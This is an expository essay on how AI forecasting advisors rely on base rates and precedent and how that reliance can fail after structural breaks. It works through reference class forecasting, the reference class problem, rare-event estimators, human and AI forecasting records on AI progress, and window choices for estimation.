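# AI Advisors and Precedent in Unprecedented Situations

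## Base rates, reference classes and new situations

Companies, governments and other organizations increasingly ask AI systems what is likely to happen and what to do about it. An AI *advisor* gives forecasts or recommendations, while people make the decisions. Such systems learn from records of the past, so their advice rests largely on *precedent*, meaning a past case, or a pattern across past cases, used to judge a present one. Precedent is a good guide most of the time, because most situations resemble earlier ones. But the conditions behind a record can change while the record stays the same. An advisor that is usually right because it follows the record may then mislead an organization. The risk depends on how often the record stops applying and whether anyone can tell when it has.

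The simplest way to use precedent is to count. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases, and the *reference class* is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. If 30 of a company's last 100 software projects finished late, the base rate of lateness in that class is 30%. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) likens this kind of forecast to reading a look-up table and gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. They presumably classed her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and read off how often such women develop the disease. Different reference classes often give different answers, so doctors who used other categories might have arrived at another number.

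The look-up works only if the frequency in the table stays stable. That stability depends on the *generating process*, the causes and incentives that produced the past pattern. A lasting change in that process is a *structural break*, and data from before the break are misleading when applied after it.

### The case for precedent

A forecaster takes the *outside view* by starting from the base rate of a reference class, and the *inside view* by starting from the particular causes of the present case. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper on risk taking, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique. They neglect past statistics and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios, so their forecasts are too optimistic.

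*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard illustration, which comes from Kahneman's own working life. A team in Israel was writing a high-school curriculum. Each member wrote down how many months the work would still take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30. A colleague then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall similar teams at the same stage. About 40% of them had given up. Of the rest, the expert could not think of one that had finished in under seven years, and judged the present team to be slightly below average. Only the question had changed since the expert's own first estimate, which was between 18 and 30 months. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

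The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman conceded in McKinsey Quarterly when he called the accuracy of the outside view in that one case "surely a fluke". He argued more generally that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies and may show that the inside view is not even close.

Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner collects past projects, enough for statistics but similar enough to compare, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. This doesn't require predicting what will go wrong in the new project. The reference class for rail had 46 projects. Their cost overruns implied that a planner willing to accept a 50% chance of going over budget should add 40% to the estimate, and one willing to accept only a 20% chance should add 57%. In 2004 consultants applied these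 figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had added a quarter to a base cost of £255 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Using the rail figures instead gave £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003, which allowed a test on real forecasts. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average overrun of 5% among 39 large transport projects approved after the change, against 38% in an earlier review for the Treasury. The two groups are not perfectly comparable, because the earlier review covered 50 public procurement projects of various kinds and Park's sample leaves out cancelled projects, which probably include some of the worst. However, a comparison with 68 American projects, whose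 planners did not use the method, also favours it. In Britain 62% of projects came in within budget, above the planners' target of 50%, while in the United States 53% did, below the target of 70%.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles from the wider literature and found generally positive results with some clear exceptions. A long case study of a Danish public project found no improvement in cost estimates. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some good dams as well as bad ones, with no overall economic gain. Some critics also doubt that optimism explains most overruns, and point to the complexity of large projects.

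Psychologists had reached a similar view of human judgment decades earlier. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, gathered 136 studies that compared people with a formula on the same predictions, including diagnoses, parole violations, job success and bankruptcies. The formula could be as simple as a count of favourable facts. It was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, about equal in another 64, and clearly less accurate in 8, where "clearly" meant a gap roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the human judges had all the information used in the formula and more. The eight studies in which people did better had no obvious feature in common that would identify a field where human judgment is more accurate.

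That is strong evidence about ordinary cases involving patients, parolees and job applicants. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after a structural break, because an average that strongly favors the formula across many settings can hide a few cases in which it failed badly. The evidence also doesn't automatically apply to every AI advisor, because Grove and Meehl counted only methods whose output anyone could reproduce exactly, and a chatbot may give different answers to the same question.

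### Broken legs, real and imagined

Paul Meehl also supplied the classic exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but a forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare in the data, and no sensible forecaster would stick with its prediction. Overriding it doesn't require statistics on injured professors, because the injury is easy to verify and its effect on the outcome is obvious.

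Most case-specific facts are less decisive, and are reasons to adjust the base rate instead of discarding it. In Kahneman's example, a forecaster must guess a woman's height and knows only the average for women in her city. On learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, the forecaster should guess higher, but still start from that average.

People are often too quick to treat their own case as an exception to the base rate. In project management, Flyvbjerg calls this uniqueness bias, the tendency of planners and managers to see their projects as more singular than they are. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) summarizes research on IT projects in which managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than other managers. This correlation doesn't show that the belief caused the poor performance, since some of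 those projects may really have been unusual and therefore harder. But the paper gives a plausible reason why it could. A manager who thinks a project is unique sees little to learn from other projects and underestimates the risks.

A situation can also be unique in ways that don't matter to a base rate. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) describes forecasters for a scheme called the A-Train who rejected comparison with other projects because every project is unique. Every railway does have a unique location and physical design. But railways closely resemble one another in how often they run over budget and how often they attract fewer passengers than forecast, and a base rate requires only this kind of similarity.

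A careful measurement of claimed exceptions comes from American bail courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning missing court or committing a new crime. It then recommends release or detention, but judges often override it. Because cases reach judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release while each judge's release rate stayed the same. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than chance.

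The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they seem to have done better by using information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence, even though that case carried almost no information about the defendant in front of them.

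Exceptions exist, and some people can spot them. But the claim that "this case is different" can be checked against past results, and in that courthouse the results were poor. An organization that lets its managers set aside an advisor's forecast whenever a case feels unusual should expect a similar mix of good and bad overrides, in proportions that vary by field. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires, and another in which doctors and their close relatives departed from medication guidelines more than other patients did, possibly because they knew more.

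### Three kinds of novelty

"This has never happened before" can describe three quite different situations, and they call for different treatment of the base rate.

A rare draw is an unlikely outcome from a process that has not changed. One of the British projects in Park's sample went 176% over budget, while the group's average overrun was 5%. That project alone is not a sign that construction had fundamentally changed. Something with a 5% chance should happen about once in twenty tries, and a forecaster who discards the base rate each time it does will forecast worse afterwards. A rare draw can, however, show that the record is too short to have measured the extremes. A sample of 46 railways provides very little information about disasters that strike one railway in a thousand. Flyvbjerg grants that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all historical precedent.

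A base rate no longer applies once the process that produced it has changed. Before 2003, British budgets were on average far too low. After the reform, planners had to raise them in line with past overruns. The historical 38% was accurate for the earlier projects, but adding it to a budget that already contained the correction would have corrected the same error twice. The old correction could also be too small, because project sponsors who know that someone will raise their estimates have a reason to submit lower ones. Several studies in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues describe this form of manipulation. A forecaster cannot determine from pre-reform data alone which of these errors to expect.

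The third situation is an outcome that nobody had listed. Such an outcome has no base rate, and when it happens, it also shows that the rates for the listed outcomes were wrong. For example, a buyer might divide 100% between a supplier delivering on time, delivering late and cancelling. If the government then seizes the factory, the buyer had assigned no probability to what happened. Critics of reference class forecasting argue that a planner can put odds on known risks but cannot model "unknown unknowns" in advance, however large the database. Defenders reply that past projects had surprises too, and that those surprises are already in the data.

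Both sides are partly right, because the answer depends on what is being forecast. The final cost of a railway includes the cost of every surprise along the way, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A base rate for total cost can therefore remain useful after a new kind of mishap, provided that mishaps overall stay about as frequent and as large as before. A forecast that divides probability among named events is more vulnerable, because a new kind of event may not be on the list.

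For the purposes of advice, a *novel situation* is a case whose generating process differs from that of every available reference class in a way that affects the outcome. This standard is demanding. A city's first tram doesn't meet it, because the project is new to the city's officials but dozens of other cities have built one. Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with projects like this, which use familiar technology but are new to the organization, because people are most optimistic about them. A fusion power plant comes much closer to meeting the definition, since nobody has built one.

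### The price of missing a break, and of blanket doubt

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, which we can use to estimate how much a rare novel case hurts an advisor that relies on precedent. The score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

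If an event has a true chance *p* and the advisor states *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The term (*f* − *p*)² is the penalty for forecasting *f* when the true probability is *p*.

Now take 100 cases. In 95 of them, the event has a 5% chance, as the record suggests. In the other 5, the process has changed and the chance is 60%. The table gives expected scores for three advisors.

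| Advisor's forecast | 95 routine cases | 5 novel cases | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 0.0475 | 0.5425 | 0.072 |
| Always 20% | 0.0700 | 0.4000 | 0.087 |
| 5% in routine cases, 60% in novel ones | 0.0475 | 0.2400 | 0.057 |

The advisor that always answers 5% does well on nearly every case, but the 5 novel cases account for about 38% of its total score. Someone who checked its record on a typical week might see no fault. The second advisor raises every forecast to 20% to allow for the unexpected. It does better on the novel cases but worse overall, because it adds a small penalty to each of the other 95 cases in order to reduce a large one on only 5. Raising every forecast by a smaller amount would not help much either. The best single number for all 100 cases is 7.75%, the average chance across them, and it lowers the score only from 0.0723 to 0.0715.

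Nearly all of the available improvement comes from knowing which cases are novel, and false alarms do serious damage to the score. Raising the forecast from 5% to 60% improves the expected score by 0.3025 in a novel case and worsens it by the same amount in a routine one, so an advisor that makes this jump gains only if more than half of the cases it flags are novel. If it catches four of the five novel cases but also flags a tenth of the routine ones, the overall score rises to about 0.089, which is worse than blanket doubt. The same detector becomes useful if the advisor changes its forecast less. The event occurs in about 21% of all flagged cases, and an advisor that answers 21% for those and 5% for the rest scores about 0.069. As with the bail judges, a hunch that a case is different can be useful even when it would be a mistake to act on it as though it were certain.

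Organizations care about more than accuracy, and the Brier score treats every case as equally important. Suppose the event causes a loss of £100,000, which the organization can prevent entirely by spending £6,000 beforehand. Protection is then worth buying whenever the chance of the event is above 6%. An organization that follows the advisor that always answers 5% never buys protection, and its expected loss over 100 cases is £775,000. If it follows the less accurate advisor that always answers 20%, it buys protection every time and spends £600,000, which is £175,000 less. If protection cost £10,000 instead, buying it every time would cost £1 million, and the more accurate advisor would be the better choice. An advisor that could recognize the novel cases would lead to a lower expected total than either at both prices. With protection at £6,000, that total would be £505,000.

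A good overall record may also mislead when stakes differ from case to case. Forecasts are *calibrated* when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events called 10% likely happen. Höltgen proves that calibrated forecasts let a decision maker predict a policy's total gain or loss if they are calibrated within each group of cases with the same stakes. Calibration over the whole set is not enough. Suppose an advisor answers 7.75% in all 100 cases and, on average, 7.75 events occur. Suppose also that the event costs £10,000 in a routine case and £1 million in a novel one, as it might if an organization has no plan for the new conditions. The advisor's forecasts imply a total loss of about £461,000, but the true expected loss is about £3.05 million.

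## Estimating a chance when no past case fits

The calculations above assumed chances of 5% and 60%. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate such numbers, and calculating a base rate requires first deciding which past cases are comparable. For an unusual case, that decision can affect the estimate more than anything in the data.

### One case, many classes

A single event belongs to many classes, and because those classes have different frequencies, the event's probability depends on which class is used. This is the *reference class problem*, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in 1949. He advised using the most specific class that has reliable data.

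Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell an old puzzle in which this advice fails. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 paid. Ten people in the crowd are boy scouts, 9 of whom paid. Three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout there. His chance of having sneaked in is 99% as a member of the crowd, 33% as a Canadian, and 10% as a scout. The most specific class is Canadian scouts, but it contains only Alfred, so there is no record to consult.

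The puzzle's figures imply that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people, but only ten paid in total. One payer must therefore be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. A forecaster who looked up the rate for any one class would miss this. If eleven people had paid, the deduction would fail, and the forecaster would have three rates and no rule for choosing among them.

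Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main interpretations of probability each have a version of the problem, whether they define probability as a frequency or as a degree of belief. A forecaster who calls 20% a personal judgment still has to decide which facts about the case should shape it. Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional on a description, such as the chance that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption. Höltgen objects that even a fixed description does not settle the number, because two mortality tables can disagree about the same group.

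Höltgen nevertheless concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, a probability is the output of a prediction method and not a property of the event, so there is no true probability to find by choosing the right class. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, and a forecaster can pick one that is expected to be calibrated on the cases that matter for the decision. A life insurer, for example, needs to know how many policyholders in each price group will die this year, so it can use any table that gets those totals right.

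Roth and Tolbert's work supports this for forecasters who make many predictions. Suppose one hospital model gives 2,000 patients an average readmission chance of 20%, and another gives the same patients 50%. The hospital then counts how many return. If 400 do, the second model was wrong about this group. If 1,000 do, the first was wrong, and if 700 do, both were. The hospital can then correct whichever model was wrong and look for the next disagreement. Two equally well-supported models therefore cannot keep disagreeing about a large share of the patients.

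But this solution needs 2,000 patients. Roth and Tolbert hold that the problem remains for a prediction about one individual. Höltgen largely concedes this, since someone who makes only a few very serious decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, can't assume that the probabilities will be calibrated over so small a set. Höltgen still sees some reason to trust a method with a good record, and backs it with a theorem. If a forecaster's probabilities are 20 points too high on average across a whole population of questions, that average error would look smaller than 5 points in fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 questions. A good record on 500 questions is therefore strong evidence about further questions from the same population, but a question about a novel situation may not come from that population. The argument works for the insurer, but it gives little help to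 a government making a single decision about something new.

### Picking the class that suits

When counting cases can't decide between two classes, people can choose the one that fits what they already believe. A long argument among bloggers about the future of AI is an example. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson took an outside view of the idea that AI would suddenly transform the world, comparing it with the few earlier jumps in the speed of economic growth, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, saw no reason to expect machines that improve their own design to behave like farms or factories. Another contributor to the forum LessWrong put the whole idea in the class of prophecies about a new world, which have a dismal record. Hanson and the LessWrong contributor both took the outside view but reached very different conclusions.

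In his 2010 post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". He argued that base rates work well when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other, as when students predict when they will finish an essay. When the new case differs more than that, he argued, no reference class has special authority, and announcing "the outside view" mainly ends the discussion.

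This is a fair account of where base rates are strongest, but it doesn't show that the inside view does better elsewhere. A causal story about an unprecedented event has no track record either, and people who think their case is special are often mistaken, as the bail judges were. People who disagree can also each choose a causal story that favors their side, just as they can with reference classes.

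In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that the phrase was being used for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several opinions and distrusting claims that sound strange. The evidence for counting outcomes in a well-matched class does not automatically apply to those other practices. He advised naming the method instead. An organization can follow this advice by asking an advisor that reports a base rate of 3% which cases it counted and what the rate would be in two or three other plausible classes. If the rates range from 10% to 99%, as they did for Alfred, that range is more informative than any single rate.

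### Formulas for events that have never happened

Sometimes a class fits well but contains no example of the event. Suppose a port has operated for 50 years and has never closed for a month. The observed frequency is zero, but a forecast of zero would be reckless, since many things happen for the first time. Statisticians have several standard ways to estimate the chance of an event that has not occurred in the record.

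The oldest is Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession*. It starts by treating every possible yearly chance between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then updates on the record. After *s* events in *n* years, the estimated chance for next year is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

For the port this gives 1/52, or about 1.9%. Adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a closure and one without, gives the same result.

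A different starting assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on chances near 0 and near 1. The estimate becomes

(*s* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

which gives 0.5/51, or about 1.0%. The choice between the two would hardly matter for a port with 10 closures in 50 years, where the estimates are 21.2% and 20.6%. With no closures, one estimate is almost twice the other, and the gap has serious consequences over longer periods. Laplace's rule implies about a 50% chance of at least one closure in the next 50 years, and Jeffreys' prior implies about 29%. The port's record cannot settle which is better.

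The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on an event's yearly chance instead of a best guess. For 50 years without the event, the limit is the yearly chance at which such a run would have only a 5% probability. If the yearly chance is *p*, the probability of the run is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is 5.8%. The shortcut 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of years, gives 6%. So an event that has not happened in 50 years could still be one that happens about once every 17 years.

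All three calculations assume that the chance is the same every year, that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, and that the record is complete. Suppose the true chance was 1% until a new labour law raised it to 20%. None of the formulas accounts for the law, so the estimates for next year stay at 1.9% and 1.0%, and the supposed upper limit stays at 6%. The estimates also adjust slowly. If the port closes twice in the following ten years, Laplace's rule gives 3/62, or 4.8%, because 50 of the 60 years counted came before the law and are no longer relevant.

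Restarting the count from the date of the law removes the irrelevant years but leaves almost no data. After one quiet year under the new law, Laplace's rule gives a chance of one in three, Jeffreys' prior gives one in four, and the upper limit is 95%. These numbers come almost entirely from the starting assumptions. A forecaster would do better to look at what happened at other ports after similar laws, if there are any such laws.

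A different formula, the *Good–Turing estimate*, covers events that nobody has listed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of items to estimate the chance that the next item will be of a new type. If a ministry has a file of 200 crises, and 30 of them are the only one of their type, the chance that the next crisis will be of a new type is about 30/200, or 15%.

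The reasoning is clearer if we remove each crisis from the file in turn. For 170 of the 200 crises, the remaining 199 include another of the same type. For the other 30, they don't, so an official who knew only the remaining 199 would have found the removed crisis new. If the next crisis comes from the same source as the others, it should be new about as often, or about 15% of the time. The ministry can then reserve 15% of its probability for "something not on this list". The buyer in the earlier example failed to do this before the government seized the supplier's factory.

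The 15% estimate doesn't predict what the new crisis will be or how much damage it will do. It also depends on how the ministry sorts its file, which is the reference class problem again. If officials define types so narrowly that every crisis is unique, the estimate rises to 100%, and if they use only "domestic" and "foreign", it falls to zero.

The estimate also assumes that the order of the crises doesn't matter. If 20 of the 30 one-off crises came among the latest 50, then at least 40% of recent crises were new when they happened, and 15% is probably too low. A forecaster who knows the dates can check for this kind of change in past crises, but can't detect one that hasn't started yet.

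### How skilled forecasters did on AI progress

Recent progress in AI has tested how people who are good with base rates handle a process with no close precedent. *Superforecasters* earned their name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government tournament on geopolitics, or by doing similarly well in later contests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to answer forecasting questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

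The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. On AI, both groups of forecasters had given low probabilities to what happened.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
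|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, though they were still surprised. Their climate forecasts make it harder to credit them with better insight. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, experts expected more from technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate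 on AI but less accurate on climate. Over the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. This supports the general case for precedent. The four AI misses are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they were not independent. Faster progress than expected would produce all four.

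The institute's newer survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), regularly asks more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, along with the public, about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing group METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

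The same survey suggests that superforecasters were learning from their mistakes. Since the previous summer, they had raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact on society about twice as much as the experts had. Although they had been more cautious than the experts in 2022, they now expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

A forecast can depend heavily on choices that the final percentage doesn't show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Mayland considered different base rates. One problem had been solved in the 25 years since the prizes began,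 but the problems were about 100 years old on average, and measuring over that longer period makes progress look much slower. The biggest influence on his forecast of 40% was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. The median forecasts for both experts and superforecasters were about 20%.

Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027 because the panel's question required official recognition, which the prize rules allow only two years or more after publication. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems in September 2026, so recognition cannot come before September 2028, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that formal validation could take several years. The 2% may therefore well earn an excellent score, but it would have badly misled an organization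 that read it as the chance of AI reaching this level by 2027. When an advisor gives a low number, it helps to ask which part of the question makes it low.

Todd's review also shows how wrong experts can be. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave 2054 as their median date for AI to solve an important open mathematical problem. Todd expected faster progress than most people but gave only a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Todd also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

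Todd's explanation is useful because it concerns the choice of precedent. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would keep that pace or return to the old one. Todd often forecast a point halfway between the two, but the faster pace continued. Extending a trend would have worked well only for someone who chose the recent trend over the longer one, and the longer one usually looks safer.

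Not everyone was too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers and expecting rapid change. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted 88% on a test of software repairs, and the result was 80.9%. Their forecasts of revenue and public opinion were less accurate. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

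*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, went too far in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which a later update raised to about 75%. An advisor that corrected for past caution by doubling every forecast of AI progress would have made new errors. The better, narrower lesson from these results is that forecasters did best where they had a recent, well-measured trend to extend, and worst where they relied on how long similar achievements had taken in the past.

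### The treaty forecasts

AI systems now forecast about as accurately overall as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, so the same difficulty now arises with AI advisors. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried two such systems, as he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He first asked them for the chance that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

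Alexander then asked about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch put it at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. These estimates were unwelcome because the AI safety movement, to which Alexander belongs, had committed much of its money and energy to securing such a treaty. Alexander set them aside, reasoning that the question fell outside what these systems are probably good at, since their tests mostly involve elections, wars and similar events within a year or so. Alexander added that AI experts, including people in the safety movement, had beaten superforecasters at predicting AI before.

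The reference class problem is severe here. The United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979 and have never signed a bilateral arms control treaty. Laplace's rule, applied to 47 years without a treaty, gives a chance of 1/49, or 2%, for next year and about 17% for the next decade. Those figures cover any arms treaty, so the chance of this particular one should be lower. A forecaster who instead counts arms treaties between the United States and its main rival at the time will find several with the Soviet Union, some with inspections, and may give a higher estimate. A forecaster who looks for treaties that slow down a commercially valuable technology with cryptographic checks will find none. The close agreement between the two systems doesn't settle which class to use, because companies usually build such systems on similar underlying models, which may favour the same class.

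The appeal to the experts' record is weaker, because that record concerns what AI can do, and a treaty depends on what governments do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, compares technical and political predictions in some of the best-known AI forecasts. Most of the technical predictions in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 held up, including chatbots that reason in writing and then act as agents. Most of its political and cultural predictions did not, including a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are also roughly on track, but it wrongly predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026. If a treaty is outside the AI systems' tested range, it is also outside that of the experts Alexander prefers.

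Another problem is that Alexander raised the objection only after getting an unwelcome answer. Halving the rate of colds by 2040 is a distant goal that nobody has achieved, but Alexander did not call that forecast out of range. Alexander admits that this is "a bad look" in an essay predicting that other people will be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

Even if the objection is valid, it does not support a higher number. If the systems are unreliable on treaties, the true chance might be 10%, but it might also be 0.1%. To argue for 10%, Alexander would need a specific reason why the past is a poor guide, such as a change in what the two governments want. Nardo may have supplied one, arguing that the politics of AI were dormant until mid-2026. If that is right, most of the 47 empty years are weak evidence. Other people can examine and dispute that argument because it makes a claim about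 the process that generates the outcomes. The objection that a question is "outside the tested range" applies to almost any important decision, so a manager could use it against every forecast that threatens a favourite project.

Alexander also had less need to reject the numbers than the essay suggests, because a low probability is not by itself a reason to give up. A campaign that costs $100 million and raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 2% breaks even if the treaty is worth $10 billion. A supporter could accept the forecast and keep working, while asking whether the same money would achieve more elsewhere.

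An organization can make the objection harder to abuse by deciding, before anyone sees the answers, which kinds of question its advisor can answer. Managers who still want to overrule a forecast can write down what has changed and what probability they would use instead. Many of these questions will take years to settle, but once enough of the quicker ones are settled, the organization could score its managers' exceptions as researchers scored those of the bail judges.

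## What a structural break does to forecasts built on past data

Even when everyone agrees that something has changed, a forecaster must decide how much of the old record to keep. In the port example, keeping all 50 years hid the effect of the new labour law, while discarding them left almost nothing to count. In simple cases, we can work out exactly when each choice gives the better forecast.

### When outdated data are worth keeping

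Suppose a company's monthly sales vary randomly around a mean of μ for *n*₁ months. The mean then moves to μ + δ and stays there for *n*₂ months. The random variation is independent from month to month and has a standard deviation of σ throughout. The best forecast for next month is the current mean, μ + δ, which the forecaster has to estimate.

The old months pull the average of all the months back towards μ. On average, it misses the current mean by

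δ*n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

This is its *bias*. With 40 old months and 4 new ones, the full average misses 91% of the shift. The average of the new months alone has no bias, but it rests on fewer observations, so chance affects it more. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the expected squared error of each estimate:

All months: [δ*n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)]² + σ² / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

New months only: σ² / *n*₂

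Dropping the old data therefore pays only when the shift, in either direction, is larger than

σ√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

With 40 old months, 4 new ones and σ = 1, the threshold is about 0.52. If sales have shifted by 0.3, the average of all 44 months has an expected squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the new months alone, so the forecaster does better to include the old data even though they are out of date. If sales have shifted by 1, the error of the full average rises to 0.85, more than three times that of the new months alone.

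The threshold depends mostly on the amount of new data. With 40 months of old data, it is 0.52 after 4 new months and 0.33 after 12. Even unlimited old data would lower the four-month threshold only to 0.50. A shift of 0.4 is therefore best ignored after four months but worth acting on after a year.

But the forecaster doesn't know δ. The obvious estimate is the difference between the new average and the old one, and its standard error is σ√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), the same as the threshold. A shift near the threshold is thus about as large as the noise in measuring it, so a forecaster can't reliably tell whether the shift is above or below the threshold.

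### Windows, weights and trends

The usual response is to choose an *estimation window*, the stretch of recent data used to fit a forecast. The econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann analysed this choice in 2007 as a trade-off between bias and variance like the one above. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 observations on each side of a break, where the estimate from a long window covering both sides is off by about half the shift. Its method switches to the short window when the squared gap between the two windows' estimates exceeds a set tolerance.

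A forecaster can also avoid an all-or-nothing choice by averaging the forecasts from several windows or by using *exponential smoothing*. Exponential smoothing gives the latest month the most weight and each earlier month a fixed fraction of the weight of the month after it. The table compares expected squared errors in the sales example four months after the shift. The last column shows exponential smoothing with 30% of the weight on the latest month and each earlier month weighted 70% as much as the month after it.

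| Size of shift | All 44 months | Last 4 months | Average of those two estimates | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

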